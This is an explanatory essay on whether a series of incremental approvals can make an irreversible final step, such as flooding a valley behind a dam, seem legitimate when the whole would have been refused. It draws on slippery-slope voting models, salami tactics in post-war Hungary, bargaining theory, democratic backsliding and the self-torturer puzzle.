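# Whether incremental approvals can make a later irreversible step seem legitimate

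## What does it mean for small approvals to carry an irreversible step?

Staged approval is a procedure in which a project needs several successive permissions, each covering one part or phase. Governments license nuclear plants, dams and new medicines this way, and many companies and committees use looser versions for large projects. The procedure lets them leave some decisions until they know more. But a body that would have rejected the whole project at the outset may, several permissions later, approve the one part that can't be undone. Even the people who voted often find it hard to tell whether the earlier permissions made that last approval a better decision or only an easier one to make.

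Suppose a water company wants to dam a river and flood the valley above it, and the law requires four permits from a regional authority. A survey permit lets engineers drill test holes, a road permit lets lorries reach the site, and a foundation permit lets the company pour concrete across the riverbed and build the dam on it. The last permit lets it flood the valley, which contains a village and a plant that grows nowhere else. If the company had asked on the first day to flood the valley, the authority would have refused by a wide margin. Instead, the authority grants the survey permit because a survey commits nobody to anything, the road permit because the farmers want a road anyway, and the foundation permit with some reluctance. Five years later, its members vote to allow the flooding, and several of them explain their vote by pointing to the three permits they have already granted.

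An irreversible step is an action that nobody can undo, or that would cost so much to undo that nobody would pay for it. Few actions are irreversible in the first sense, so in practice the second matters more. The company could drain its reservoir, but it could not bring back the plant, or the village as it was. The earlier steps are also permanent to a lesser degree. The engineers can plug the test holes in a week, but tearing up the road would take a season, and most owners would leave a concrete foundation where it is. How irreversible a step is therefore depends on how much of the earlier state could be restored, how much that would cost, and how long it would take. Refusing permission to flood the valley also has consequences, such as leaving a town downstream short of water for another year, but a refusal is easier to reverse than the flooding because the company can usually apply again.

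Outright refusal means the refusal the authority would have given if the company had presented the whole sequence as a single decision at the start. This is hard to prove because the authority never held that vote. It is also only a benchmark, since an authority that knew nothing about the rock might have been wrong to refuse. *Managing Incremental Commitment*, a paper on decision analysis, explains that people often pursue an objective in increments they can reconsider as they learn more, and that treating such a strategy as one indivisible commitment can distort the comparison between options. An authority can therefore consistently oppose the dam and approve the survey. It is puzzling, though, if the authority learns nothing in the dam's favour and approves it anyway.

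"Legitimate" has two senses, and staged approval tends to make them diverge. Perceived legitimacy is the belief of those concerned that a decision was properly made and that they should accept it. Justified legitimacy means that the decision was in fact properly made, by someone entitled to make it and for adequate reasons. A questionnaire can measure only the first. If the authority held one open hearing on the entire dam, weighed the valley against the town's water, and approved the dam for good reasons, half the village might still think the company had bought the vote. In the staged version, the villagers may accept the flood because they have sat through four hearings and seen four permits, even though the chairman ruled the flooding out of order at the first three hearings and treated it as settled at the fourth. Valid permits for the parts amount to permission for the whole only if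 someone entitled to give that permission considered the whole.

### What the earlier permits change

By the day of the last vote, the facts may have changed. The survey may have found excellent rock, making the dam a better project than it first looked. The company may also have spent nine-tenths of the money. That money is a sunk cost, which no later choice can recover, so the authority now weighs the value of the water against the loss of the valley and the remaining tenth of the price, rather than the full price. The new road may have brought loggers, leaving less of the valley to save. Each of these changes strengthens the argument for the last step, and a fair-minded newcomer who joined the authority that morning could see that. The newcomer could also consistently hold that the flooding is now worth approving and that the dam was never worth starting.

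The members' judgment may have changed even though the facts have not. They have grown used to the dam. Some have defended it in the local paper and would feel foolish turning on it now, and the flooding, which sounded monstrous five years ago, now sounds like a routine next step. The newcomer, who has none of this history, would read the same file and refuse. This is the only case in which the earlier approvals make the flooding seem more legitimate while nothing has made it a better decision.

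Or the authority may have lost the power to refuse. Perhaps the foundation permit carried a compensation clause that would bankrupt the region if the project stopped, or the families most opposed to the dam sold up when the lorries came and no longer vote there. The members might then vote for the flooding even though they think it plainly wrong, and the newcomer's opinion would make no difference. Their approval would be weak evidence that the dam is justified, or even that they believe it is.

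Actual cases mix these effects, sometimes within a single step. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, Volokh (2003) lists ways in which a law requiring gun owners to register their weapons might lead to confiscation. With a register, the police know which houses to search, so confiscation is easier. The register may also supply the "probable cause" that American constitutional law requires for a search. Both are changes of fact, one practical and one legal. Registration might instead lead people to see gun ownership as a privilege granted by the state, or they might think it too minor to bother about and then think the same of the next small measure. If the paperwork puts people off buying guns, gun owners become a smaller voting bloc and lose some of their power to resist. Volokh's remaining route, the momentum that gun-control campaigners gain from a first win, seems to fall between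 opinion and power.

Volokh, a law professor, found only the cheaper searches and the probable cause fairly plausible in this example. Although this is one lawyer's hunch about a hypothetical, it is still useful because people usually take "slippery slope" to mean that attitudes gradually soften, and he argued that a first step can lead to a later one without changing anyone's moral views. He also noted that a first step can make a later one less likely. A survey that finds a fault line under the dam would have this effect.

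His definition of a slippery slope is wider than staged approval. It covers every case where a decision that someone might find appealing materially raises the chance that *others* will later make a decision that this person opposes. The later decision need not resemble the earlier one, and nobody need have planned it. In a staged approval, the last step is in the plans from the start, and everyone knows that the application is coming. Often the same body makes both the first and last decisions, so the "others" are its own members a few years later.

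### Where the idea comes from

The worry is old. Volokh quotes James Madison's advice "to take alarm at the first experiment on our liberties", and Edmund Burke's remark that the American colonists, unlike other peoples, judged a bad principle in government before they had felt any harm from it. The best-known short statement of the argument is a parody. Cornford (1908), in *Microcosmographia Academica*, a mock handbook of university politics, offered ambitious young academics a set of all-purpose reasons for doing nothing. One was the Principle of the Wedge, that "you should not act justly now for fear of raising expectations" of greater justice that you might then be too timid to deliver. Another was the Principle of the Dangerous Precedent, that you should not take an admittedly right action for fear that some timid successor will go wrong in a future case that looks similar but is essentially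 different. Cornford concluded that "nothing should ever be done for the first time".

Cornford's joke contains a serious objection. He pointed out that people who use the wedge argument concede that they cannot show the present step to be unjust, since if they could, they would need no other argument. He was right, but an opponent of the dam can readily agree that drilling test holes harms nobody. Cornford also made the later act in his example a just one, so the only thing left to fear was the committee's own cowardice. Flooding the valley is a different sort of act. His remark about precedent is a stronger objection, because if the future case really is different, a clear-headed committee can say so when it arrives. Volokh answered ninety-five years later that even when a good line exists, one has to ask whether the citizens, judges and legislators of the day are likely to draw it. He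 still granted part of Cornford's complaint, acknowledging that some worthwhile first steps fail because a few swing voters fear the next one.

"Salami tactics" means taking in small slices what people would resist losing all at once. It describes the same pattern as Cornford's wedge, which was an excuse for refusing, but from the side of those who want to get something through. The phrase comes from post-war Hungary. In the election of November 1945, the Smallholders' Party won 56 per cent of the vote and the Communists 17. In *How we took over Hungary*, an address to a party training course, the Communist leader Rakosi (1952) explained how his party nevertheless came to govern alone. In March 1946, after a demonstration of more than 40,000 people in Budapest, the Smallholders expelled 21 of their own deputies whom the Communists had denounced as reactionaries. Further expulsions followed,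 and Rakosi said the party called this "salami tactics". He described the takeover of the economy in similar terms. The Communists first asked for government control of the banks and later for nationalisation of the largest ones. In industry they began with the mines, then moved on to the big machine works and foundries. The whole process took four or five phases over several years. Rakosi said they opened with modest claims to keep their opponents from joining forces.

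Rakosi may not have invented the phrase, though he is often credited with it. Popik's web entry *Salami Tactics* reproduces the Oxford English Dictionary's citations. The earliest is a magazine report of 9 June 1947 that people in Budapest were saying Rakosi had "eaten the last of the salami". *Salami and Reparations* quotes another translation of his account, "In those days this was called 'salami tactics'", which sounds as if he was repeating a name already in use. A rival story credits Zoltán Pfeiffer, an opponent whose party Rakosi called treacherous in his address. The line about "thin slice after thin slice" comes from the 1952 report in Time and does not appear in the English text of the address.

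Rakosi's address is unusually good evidence for the definition's condition of outright refusal, because he admitted that a request for the whole would have failed. In 1945, he said, the party discussed its final aim, the dictatorship of the proletariat, only in closed meetings, since even a theoretical discussion of it "would have caused alarm among our partners in coalition". People who make a series of small requests rarely put that on record. But the Hungarian case is a poor example of approval. Soviet troops occupied the country, and the Communists held the security police, which Time noted they had insisted on controlling entirely from the start. The Smallholders gave way mostly because they were losing the power to do anything else, and there is little sign that anyone persuaded them. The address is also a victor's account, and it probably presents events as planned when they owed a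 good deal to changes of policy in Moscow.

In 1966 the economist Alfred Kahn called the problem "the tyranny of small decisions", and in his version nobody plots the outcome. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) quotes his article and retells the case of a passenger railway that served Ithaca, New York, where Kahn taught at Cornell University. In the 1950s the railway was the only way into town that worked in all weather, but it was slow and uncomfortable, and people drove, flew or took the bus whenever they could. The line did not earn enough to continue, and the railway closed it in May 1959, to the travellers' dismay.

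Kahn's explanation is that the choices differ in size. A traveller decides about one trip on one day, while the railway decides whether there will be a line at all by adding up what it expects thousands of travellers to do. When someone drives on a fine Tuesday, the railway can learn that they preferred to drive that day, but not how much they value knowing that a train will run in a blizzard. Kahn argued that if a hundred consumers each choose *x*, and the market adds these choices up into a large decision *X* = 100*x*, it does not follow that the same hundred would have voted for *X* if asked. The consumer, he wrote, may be "victimized by the narrowness of the contexts in which he exercises his sovereignty".

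The retelling goes a little further than Kahn did when it concludes that both sides reached an outcome no one preferred. In the quoted passage, Kahn claims only that the travellers would not necessarily have voted for the closure. People can be dismayed by a closure without being willing to pay to prevent it, and if the railway had asked each traveller for a yearly sum to keep the trains running, too few might have paid.

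In both Kahn's case and the dam, a run of small choices leads to a large result, but Kahn's case has no approver. The travellers in Ithaca chose separately, mostly without thinking about the railway's future, and none of them could have saved it by choosing differently. So explanations that depend on a decider's history, such as embarrassment, habit or having said yes before, don't apply there. The regional authority, by contrast, takes all four decisions about the dam itself and could have insisted on discussing the whole project at any of them. The dam would be much more like Kahn's railway if a law split up the permits. If a geology office allowed the survey, a highways department the road and a building inspector the foundation, each would decide within its own narrow context, and the authority with the last permit would first consider the project when the wall was already finished.

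## How can every step win approval when the whole would be refused?

Every step can win approval when the whole would be refused, even if nobody reasons badly at the last vote. Suppose one authority decides every stage of the dam, its members' values never change, and they can measure everything on one scale. The first stage, which covers the survey, the road and the foundation, costs C1. C2 is the money still to spend on the last stage plus the loss of the valley. The region gets the benefit of the water, B, only if it completes both stages.

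On the first day, the authority compares the dam's benefit, B, with its full cost, C1 + C2, and refuses the dam if B is smaller. By the last day it has spent C1 and can't get it back, so it compares B with C2 alone and approves the flooding if B is larger. If B lies between C2 and C1 + C2, the authority will therefore refuse the whole dam at the start but approve the last stage at the end. That range is C1 wide, so a more expensive first stage makes it wider.

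Let B be 70, C1 be 40 and C2 be 50. The whole dam costs 90 and returns 70, a loss of 20. Once the foundation is built, stopping leaves the authority down 40. Flooding the valley costs another 50 and returns 70, which leaves the authority down only 20. The last step therefore gains 20 even though the dam as a whole loses 20. A member who voted no out of loyalty to the original refusal would double the region's loss from 20 to 40.

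The textbook advice is to ignore sunk costs, and following it here leads to approving the flooding. The sunk cost fallacy, which a later section covers, would be to approve the flooding because 40 had already gone, even if B were only 45.

The earlier spending matters only because of what it built. If a flood washed the foundation away, the 40 would still be spent, but the remaining cost would return to 90 because the company would have to build again, and the authority should refuse. It should also refuse if it could sell the works for 30, because flooding would gain only 20. The last stage passes if B − C2 is more than the authority could recover by stopping. A concrete wall across a riverbed has almost no other use, so dams fit this pattern better than a fleet of lorries would.

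### How the first stage gets through

An authority that looks ahead starts from the last decision and works backwards. It can see that it will approve the flooding once the foundation is there, so granting the foundation permit would lead to a total loss of 20. It would lose nothing by refusing, so it refuses. The same reasoning works for any number of stages. The gains and losses of the steps add up to the gain or loss of the whole (here, −40 and +20 make −20), so if the whole is a loss, at least one step must be a loss when the authority takes it, though not necessarily the last. A single approver with fixed values and correct figures therefore can't find every step worthwhile and still find the whole a loss.

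The forecast may have been too high. If the engineers promise a benefit of 100, the dam appears to have a net benefit of 10, and the authority approves the foundation. The true figure of 70 emerges later, when it is still enough to justify the flooding. The promised benefit has to exceed 90 on the first day, but after that the project can continue as long as the figure stays above 50, which gives an applicant a reason to make an optimistic forecast at the start. This authority would have refused the whole dam on the first day only if someone had given it the true figures.

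Or the authority may treat the stages as separate matters. The company sets the water's benefit of 70 against a cost of 40 at the foundation hearing, and the same 70 against a cost of 50 at the flooding hearing. The authority approves both stages because the company counts the benefit twice and nobody compares it with the total cost of 90.

Different people may also decide different steps. An official who cares little about rare plants might put C2 at 25, expect the dam to gain 5, and approve the foundation. Her successor puts C2 at 50 and would never have started the dam, but he inherits the foundation and gains 20 by continuing. Both calculated correctly but valued the valley differently, so the outcome depended on the order in which they held office.

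### When several people vote

The rule that the steps must add up doesn't protect a committee or an electorate, because different people can make up the majority at each vote. Volokh gave the example of a legislature considering video cameras on street lamps. In the modest version, the police recycle the tapes every day and use no face-recognition software. In the full version, they archive the tapes and use the software. He assumed that a change needs 55 per cent of the vote, because real legislatures have obstacles to change, such as second chambers and vetoes.

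If cost didn't matter, 20 per cent of voters would want no cameras, 20 per cent would want only the modest version, and 60 per cent would want full surveillance. But 30 per cent of those who would want cameras, whether modest or full, think they are too expensive to install, which divides the voters into four groups.

| Group | Share | Ranking, best to worst | None to modest | Modest to full | None to full |
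|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | 26% | none, modest, full | no | no | no |
| Thrifty | 18% | none, full, modest | no | yes | no |
| Moderates | 14% | modest, none, full | yes | no | no |
| Enthusiasts | 42% | full, modest, none | yes | yes | yes |
| Total in favour | | | 56% | 60% | 42% |

A proposal for immediate full surveillance gets only the enthusiasts' 42 per cent and fails. A proposal for modest cameras gets the enthusiasts and the moderates, 56 per cent, and passes. A few years later someone proposes archiving the tapes and adding the software. The moderates now vote no, but the thrifty vote yes. They had opposed the cameras because of the price, but now that the cameras are up, they want what Volokh calls "the most bang for the buck". The extension passes with 60 per cent.

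No voter changed their mind about surveillance, and only the enthusiasts voted yes both times. The moderates have cause for regret, because the first proposal would have failed without their 14 per cent, and by supporting it they helped bring about the result they liked least.

The thrifty voters have a multi-peaked preference, meaning they prefer both extremes to the position between them. The lone authority had one too. It ranked no dam first (0), a finished dam second (−20) and an abandoned foundation last (−40).

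The slide can't happen if voters have single-peaked preferences, meaning that they like a position less the further it lies from their favourite. In Volokh's illustration, 30 per cent want no cameras, 40 per cent want the modest version and 30 per cent want full surveillance. The moderates join the enthusiasts to install the cameras, then join the opponents to block the extension, which gets 30 per cent. Whatever the split, a voter with single-peaked preferences who ranks full surveillance above modest cameras must like full surveillance best of all, and so would have voted for it at the start. The extension therefore can't get more votes than the direct move would have got. In the first example it got 18 points more, all from the thrifty group.

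Before any money is spent, modest cameras beat no cameras by 56 to 44, full surveillance beats modest cameras by 60 to 40, and no cameras beat full surveillance by 58 to 42. Voting theorists call this a cycle, and a legislature that could undo every step for free might go round it forever. Because the spending is irreversible, this legislature stops at full surveillance, even though a majority would have preferred no cameras at the outset. Once the money is spent, the thrifty no longer have a reason to support scrapping the system, so a proposal to scrap it gets 40 per cent.

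*Enforcement Need Slippery Slopes*, a Volokh Conspiracy blog post that republishes part of Volokh's article, has a similar example about banning marijuana that doesn't depend on money. The swing voters would rather keep the drug legal, but once it is banned they prefer harsh enforcement to letting people ignore the ban, because they care about respect for the law. A harshly enforced ban gets 50 per cent at the start and fails. A lightly enforced ban gets 60 per cent, and a later move to harsh enforcement also gets 60 per cent. Volokh's real-life model for the swing voter is William Howard Taft, who opposed Prohibition before it became law because he thought it nearly unenforceable, and afterwards upheld warrantless wiretaps to enforce it.

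In the marijuana example, the voters who switch from opposing a harsh ban to supporting one are 20 per cent of the electorate. Volokh noted that 2 per cent could be enough. If 54 per cent want the harsh ban from the start, they fall short of the 55 per cent they need, but a different 2 per cent can join them at each of the two smaller votes. He thought this version less plausible. It also works only under the supermajority rule, since a simple majority would have passed the harsh ban at the start. The camera example doesn't have this weakness, because 42 per cent loses under either rule.

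A first step can also make the next one easier by teaching people how to carry it out. Many voters oppose a new scheme, such as school vouchers or private pensions, because they expect the government to bungle it. If a small version runs for a few years and officials fix its faults, those voters may come to trust the government with a large one. This is ordinary learning for anyone who objected only to the bungling. But Volokh pointed out that a successful trial is bad news for someone who opposes the large scheme on principle, and such a person might vote against the trial for that reason.

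All these percentages are invented. Volokh called the camera figures "highly stylized" and said that with a different mix of opinions the slide might not happen. As evidence from outside the model, he noted that gun registration was eventually followed by confiscation in England, New York City and Australia, though he accepted that nobody can be sure registration helped cause it. Those three cases are weak support without a count of the places that registered guns and never confiscated them. The tables do show that the slide can happen without attitudes softening. Volokh treats changed attitudes as a separate mechanism, which is discussed later with precedent.

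### An opponent who chooses the slices

In the camera example, the steps are the proposals that happened to come up. Someone who wants the whole can do better by choosing how to divide it. Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about nuclear strategy, gave the example in *Arms and Influence* (1966) of a child whose parents have told him not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades about. Each step is not much worse than what his parents let pass a minute earlier. Schelling explained that a threat to punish any crossing of a line works poorly when the intrusion is a matter of degree, because an intruder can start below the level that would provoke a response and go further gradually.

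The parents might simply be inattentive, but *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) showed that salami tactics can also work against someone who sees exactly what is coming. In its model, two states share a territory. In each period one state, the taker, announces a new division, and the other, the holder, either accepts it or goes to war. War harms both states and ends with one of them owning everything. The taker's chance of winning increases with the territory it held in the previous period, so each concession weakens the holder in the next period, and both states know all of this.

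Suppose owning the whole territory for one period is worth 1, and each side values the next period at nine-tenths of the present one, so that owning everything forever is worth 10. Each state begins with half the land, its chance of winning a war equals its share of the land, and a war reduces the holder's payoff by 1. Keeping its half forever would be worth 5 to the holder. Fighting now is worth 4, because an even chance of winning 10 is worth 5 and the war subtracts 1. If the taker demands everything at once, the holder gets nothing by accepting, so it fights.

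Now suppose the taker demands one hundredth of the territory. If the holder accepts, it keeps 0.49 for this period. It could still fight in the next period, with a 49 per cent chance of winning, and that would be worth 3.9, or 3.51 after discounting. Accepting is therefore worth 4.00, the same as fighting now, and it would be worth more if the taker asked for slightly less. So the taker demands one hundredth and gets it. In the next period the holder is a little weaker, faces the same choice and accepts again. In Fearon's general formula, the slice is the holder's cost of war multiplied by (1 − δ)², where δ is the weight each side gives to the next period. When the odds of winning match each side's share of the land, the slices continue until the holder has nothing left.

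The holder would like to threaten to fight for every hundredth. If the taker believed the threat, it would ask for nothing, and the holder would keep its 5. But a threat is credible only if whoever makes it would want to carry it out when the time came. Faced with a demand for half of one hundredth, the holder would get 4.05 by accepting and 4 by fighting, so it would back down, and the taker knows this. Nor can the taker credibly promise to stop, because once it is stronger it will have reason to ask for more. The holder therefore can't escape the sequence even though it can foresee all of it, whereas the authority in the dam example could have avoided its problem by looking ahead.

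Fearon found that the holder resists harder because it knows that every concession weakens it, but this only slows its losses. If the land had no effect on the odds of winning, the taker could demand a tenth of the territory immediately, and the holder would accept and lose no more. When land does affect the odds, the holder gives up only a hundredth at a time, so it takes ten periods to lose the same tenth, but the losses continue after that.

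The outcome depends on how much power shifts when territory changes hands. If losing land near an even split reduces the holder's chance of winning only half as fast as before, and the other figures are unchanged, the slices get steadily smaller and the holder permanently keeps about 30 per cent of the land. It then has a 40 per cent chance of winning a war, so it would fight rather than give up more. If power shifts faster than territory, the side that starts smaller loses almost everything. Fearon showed that these two results hold under nearly any bargaining procedure, provided that the two sides avoid war and the border moves in only one direction. The proportional case in the worked figures is less robust because it depends on the taker being able to make take-it-or-leave-it demands.

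He also identified conditions under which the holder fights. One is that the stakes can't be divided finely enough. If the smallest possible concession in the worked example were a twentieth of the territory, the holder would refuse it, because accepting would be worth 3.6 and fighting 4. Another is a sudden jump in power. Fearon mentioned the Golan Heights as ground whose loss would cost a state far more bargaining power than its size suggests. Even then, war follows only if the other side is dissatisfied enough to fight for the concession, and otherwise the border stays where it is.

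The Communists' campaign in Hungary resembles the model in that each Smallholder deputy they forced out left one fewer to oppose the next expulsion. Unlike in the model, nobody in Hungary was choosing freely between acceptance and war. The model also leaves out some of the reasons real victims resist. Fearon asked why Finland fought the Soviet Union in 1939 and Chechnya fought Russia in 1994 when each could expect to lose. He suggested that they might have been protecting a reputation or hoping for help from other powers, or that their leaders might have had different incentives from their citizens. A licensing authority usually has more of these reasons to resist than a lone state, because it will face other applicants who are watching how it behaves.

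### Voters and a government that erodes elections

Luo and Przeworski (2023), in *Democracy and its Vulnerabilities*, asked how people can fail to react in time to small steps that end in catastrophe. Their subject is democratic backsliding, in which an elected government takes every chance to make itself harder to vote out. Grillo, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Theories of Democratic Backsliding*, explain that in their model the incumbent can tilt the next election a little further in his favour in each period, and the tilt accumulates. The model's voters value democracy only because it lets them replace a leader with a better one.

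In each period, the incumbent faces a challenger who either wants the same policies as the voters or is an extremist further from them than the incumbent is. If the challenger is an extremist and the incumbent has tilted the rules, voters must choose between better policy now and a better chance of removing him later.

Suppose the incumbent's position is 0.2 away from what voters want and an extremist's is 1 away. If harm is the square of the distance, as in Grillo and colleagues' general framework, the incumbent does voters 0.04 of harm per period and an extremist does 1. If only one challenger in ten shares the voters' views, the power to replace the incumbent would spare them 0.04 of harm about once every ten periods. Using it to elect an extremist by mistake would add 0.96. Voters therefore have reason to give up a little of that power each time, and the incumbent keeps tilting the elections.

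Backsliding can also happen when the incumbent is so unpopular that voters oppose him whoever the challenger is. He can't win their support by behaving well, so he may as well rig what he can. *Democracy and Its Vulnerabilities* (Luo and Przeworski 2019), the working paper that preceded the article, called this route "polarization" and the popular leader's route "populism". In its model, democracy survives when the opposing politicians are neither very attractive nor very unattractive to voters, and even then voters have to let an appealing incumbent gain some security in office.

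Neither route exactly fits the pattern of voters approving every step but rejecting the whole. Under populism, voters consent knowingly, and they might well accept the final result too if they liked the leader and the alternative was an extremist. They can't have the same leader with fair elections, because he will tilt the rules whenever they support him. Under polarization, voters reject the steps, but the steps happen anyway because voting against the incumbent no longer reliably removes him.

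Grillo and colleagues also discuss a 2023 model by Howell and others in which the approver is closer to a licensing authority. A legislature or court can veto each extension of an executive's powers, but it hesitates because an emergency might arise in which it would want the executive to have them. The executive keeps any extension already allowed, even if the next one is blocked. Refusing the first request therefore keeps policy where it was, but refusing the third leaves the first two extensions in place. Each approval gradually reduces what a later veto can achieve.

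In *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding*, Haggard and Kaufman (2021) drew on sixteen cases in Latin America, Eastern Europe, Africa and the United States and gave an explanation that relies less on calculation. They argued that small abuses of power divide and disorient the opposition. People who can't agree on whether a measure is serious are unlikely to resist it together, whatever each would decide alone. Because backsliding took place in all sixteen cases, they can't show how often an opposition stopped it early.

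### What the approver must fail to foresee, or cannot promise

Volokh accepted that slippery slopes are unlikely among fully rational voters who have unlimited time for politics and single-peaked preferences, because a policy that is unpopular today will still be unpopular after the first step. Each of the models above drops at least one of these assumptions. The lone authority has the least excuse for missing the slope, because it decides both stages itself and so has to foresee only its own later vote and get the figures roughly right.

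The moderates in the camera example have a harder task because they have to predict what other people will do. Volokh proposed that people in this position ask how much they like the first step, how much they dislike the later one, and how likely the first is to lead others to the second. Suppose a moderate values modest cameras at 10 and full surveillance at −30, both compared with no cameras. If the chance that modest cameras lead to full surveillance is *q*, the expected value of voting for the cameras is 10(1 − *q*) − 30*q*, which is positive only when *q* is below one in four. In the table, full surveillance is certain to follow, so the moderates should vote no. If the thrifty group were much smaller, the moderates could safely vote yes.

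A moderate who votes no to prevent a later step also gives up cameras that might have reduced crime without harming anyone. Volokh called this loss the slippery slope inefficiency. His critics sometimes reply that a society that can stop now will be able to stop later. Volokh answered that a "different 'we'" is involved, because the people who would stop later won't be the ones with the votes.

A promise to stop faces the same problem as Fearon's holder. Suppose the regional authority grants the foundation permit with a clause saying it may still refuse the flooding. With B at 70 and C2 at 50, the company can disregard the clause, because the authority would lose 20 by using it on the last day. The authority would use it only if B fell below 50, so the clause guards only against a last step that is bad even with the foundation already standing. To make a refusal believable with B at 70, the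 authority would need to fix something in advance that raises C2 or makes the last step illegal, much as a city might deliberately buy cameras that can't run face-recognition software.

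## Is it irrational to accept each step and reject where they lead?

The dam arithmetic implies that a single approver with fixed values and correct figures can't reasonably accept every step towards a result it would reject. *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes a person for whom this rule seems to fail.

A man agrees to wear a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0, which is off, to 1,000. Each week he may leave the dial where it is or turn it up by one setting and get $10,000. He can never turn it down. At the start of each week he may try out any settings before the dial goes back to its place, so he can confirm that the current rises too little from one setting to the next for him to feel the difference. But he can easily tell apart settings that are far from each other, and at setting 1,000 he would gladly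 return his $10 million to be at 0 again. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, pointed out that the pain need not be very intense at any one moment for him to want this, because it will last for the rest of his life.

He prefers setting 1 to setting 0 because he feels the same and has $10,000 more. For the same reason he prefers 2 to 1, 3 to 2, and so on up to 1,000. Yet he prefers 0 to 1,000. His preferences form a cycle, as the majority votes did in the camera example, though there each voter's own ranking was consistent and only the majority's preferences were cyclic. If he decides each week by comparing the two settings on offer, he will choose the higher one every time. After 1,000 weeks, just over nineteen years, he will be at a setting he would give up his whole fortune to leave. If someone then let him buy his way back to 0, he would pay and be ready to start again. Standard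 decision theory counts cyclic preferences as irrational partly because they can lead to this.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* calls this a dynamic choice problem, in which a series of choices serves a person's concerns badly even though each choice seems well suited to them. Quinn's device is fanciful, but Portmore's *What's a rational self-torturer to do?* gives more ordinary examples. One is a smoker who would always rather quit after one more cigarette than before it, but would rather quit now than never. Another is a government authority deciding how many citizens to order to cut their carbon emissions. Whatever the number, it would rather order one fewer, but it would rather order everyone than no one.

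The dam authority could get into the same position if the company asked every month to raise the reservoir by a centimetre. Nobody on the shore would notice a centimetre, and each would bring the town some money. A thousand would put the village permanently under ten metres of water.

White thought it fairly clear that the self-torturer should turn the dial up a few times and stop well before the pain gets bad. It is harder to explain what is wrong with going all the way to 1,000 if every turn looked sensible, or what could justify stopping at 300 when 301 looks better.

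### Replies that deny the cycle

The quickest solution is to deny that neighbouring settings are equally painful. A blog post, *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2011), argues that if 0 felt exactly like 1, 1 like 2, and so on, then 0 would feel exactly like 1,000, which it does not. Some settings must therefore hurt more than the one before, even if the man can't detect it. If he can weigh pain against money, one setting is best for him, and he is unsure which.

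Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, discuss a version of this reply by Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy. The self-torturer tries the settings in different orders, describes how each one feels, and later sees how often he used each description. He might have called one setting "slightly painful" 96.3 per cent of the time and "moderately painful" the other 3.7 per cent, and the next setting 96 and 4 per cent. Arntzenius and McCarthy argued that he should treat this difference as a sign that the second setting hurts more. By the same reasoning, the authority should trust a gauge over the view from the shore and count every centimetre as a small part of the loss of the village.

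This works only if the man cares about pain he can't notice. Joe Rachiele objected in a comment on the post that Quinn's man cares only about noticeable differences, so he has nothing to be uncertain about. The post's author replied that such preferences are unreasonable, because "not noticeably worse than" can hold between every pair of neighbours in a series and fail between its ends, and value can't work that way.

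Tenenbaum and Raffman had another objection, which doesn't depend on anything being too small to notice. Suppose each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. A smoker with steady preferences then faces the same choice every time, so there is no tipping point. Under standard theory, a lifetime of smoking can still be irrational, but only if the first cigarette is irrational for the same reason as the ten-thousandth.

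In *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, Elson defended standard theory by arguing that the puzzle is a case of the sorites, or paradox of the heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap. Anyone who applies that rule often enough to a heap of 10,000 grains must conclude that five grains are a heap. Some philosophers think "heap" has no exact boundary, and others think it has one that nobody can know. They largely agree that the rule is false, even though nobody can identify the grain at which it fails.

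The self-torturer relies on a similar rule, that one more turn is always worth $10,000. To show how this rule could fail, Elson put invented numbers on the man's values. The money from each turn is worth 5 units to him, and his total pain is about 1.333 raised to the power of the setting. He should take the tenth turn, which adds about 4.4 units of pain, but not the eleventh, which adds about 5.9. From setting 16 onwards, he is worse off than he was at 0. Nobody's values are this exact, so the point where turns stop being worthwhile is blurred, but not every turn is worthwhile.

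Tenenbaum and Raffman had anticipated the comparison with heaps and rejected it. They thought that even if the self-torturer is trying to find where bearable pain becomes unbearable, he must also judge at every setting whether a little more pain is worth $10,000, and that the puzzle comes from having to make that judgment. Elson replied that whether the pain is worth the money can be as vague as whether something is a heap, with clear cases at each end and unclear ones in between.

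On Elson's view, an authority asked to allow step *n* can't rely on "one more centimetre never matters", though he can't tell it which centimetre does. He also distinguished cases where it can be too late to start from cases where stopping late still helps, which is useful to an authority that fears it has already gone too far. He took from Richard Tuck the example of a shepherd who wants to build a cairn, a pile of stones marking a path, and keeps putting it off because one stone makes no difference. In Elson's version, a cairn needs 15 stones, each takes half an hour to move, and nightfall is ten hours away. The shepherd should watch television for two and a half hours and then start. If he misses that moment, he should not start at all, because part of a cairn is worth nothing to him. A self-torturer who has gone too far, however, should still stop, because every further turn makes his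 life worse. In the valley, once the last of the rare plants have drowned, refusing another centimetre can't save the species, but it can still save the houses higher up the slope.

### Replies that accept the cycle

Quinn took the man's preferences as given and advised him to choose a reasonable stopping point at the start and keep to it. White quotes his principle that "a reasonable strategy that correctly anticipated all facts (including facts about preferences) still binds". Suppose the man planned to stop at 300. When he gets there he will prefer 301, but he knew this when he made the plan, so it gives him no reason to change it. Only something he had not anticipated could. The case for turning the dial is as strong at 300 as at 299, and only the plan makes 300 the place to stop. An authority that had decided at the outset to let the water rise by fifty centimetres should therefore refuse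 the fifty-first, unless it has since learned something unexpected.

Tenenbaum and Raffman asked what is wrong with someone who plans to stop at setting 25, changes her mind when she gets there, and stops at 26, which she prefers. White objected that many people never make a plan. A man who assumes he will stop in time and ends up at 1,000 has clearly gone wrong, though he has broken no plan. White argued that his mistake isn't just the failure to plan, because another man with no plan might happen to stop at a sensible setting and so avoid the serious error.

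White proposed judging the man by the plans it would have been reasonable for him to make at the start, even if he made none. An authority asked for step *n* would work out where a sensible body, seeing the whole series in advance, might have set the limit. If *n* lies beyond every such limit, it should refuse. Someone who got a single offer to move from 300 to 301, with no series before or after it, could reasonably take the money, while a man who had already turned the dial 300 times might have to decline. Two authorities with different histories could therefore be right to answer identical requests differently. White defended the proposal against the charge that he had devised it only to solve this puzzle. It still seems odd that a plan nobody made should bind anyone. The proposal also leaves the choice open where reasonable plans differ, as for a man at 310 when one sensible plan stops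 at 300 and another at 320.

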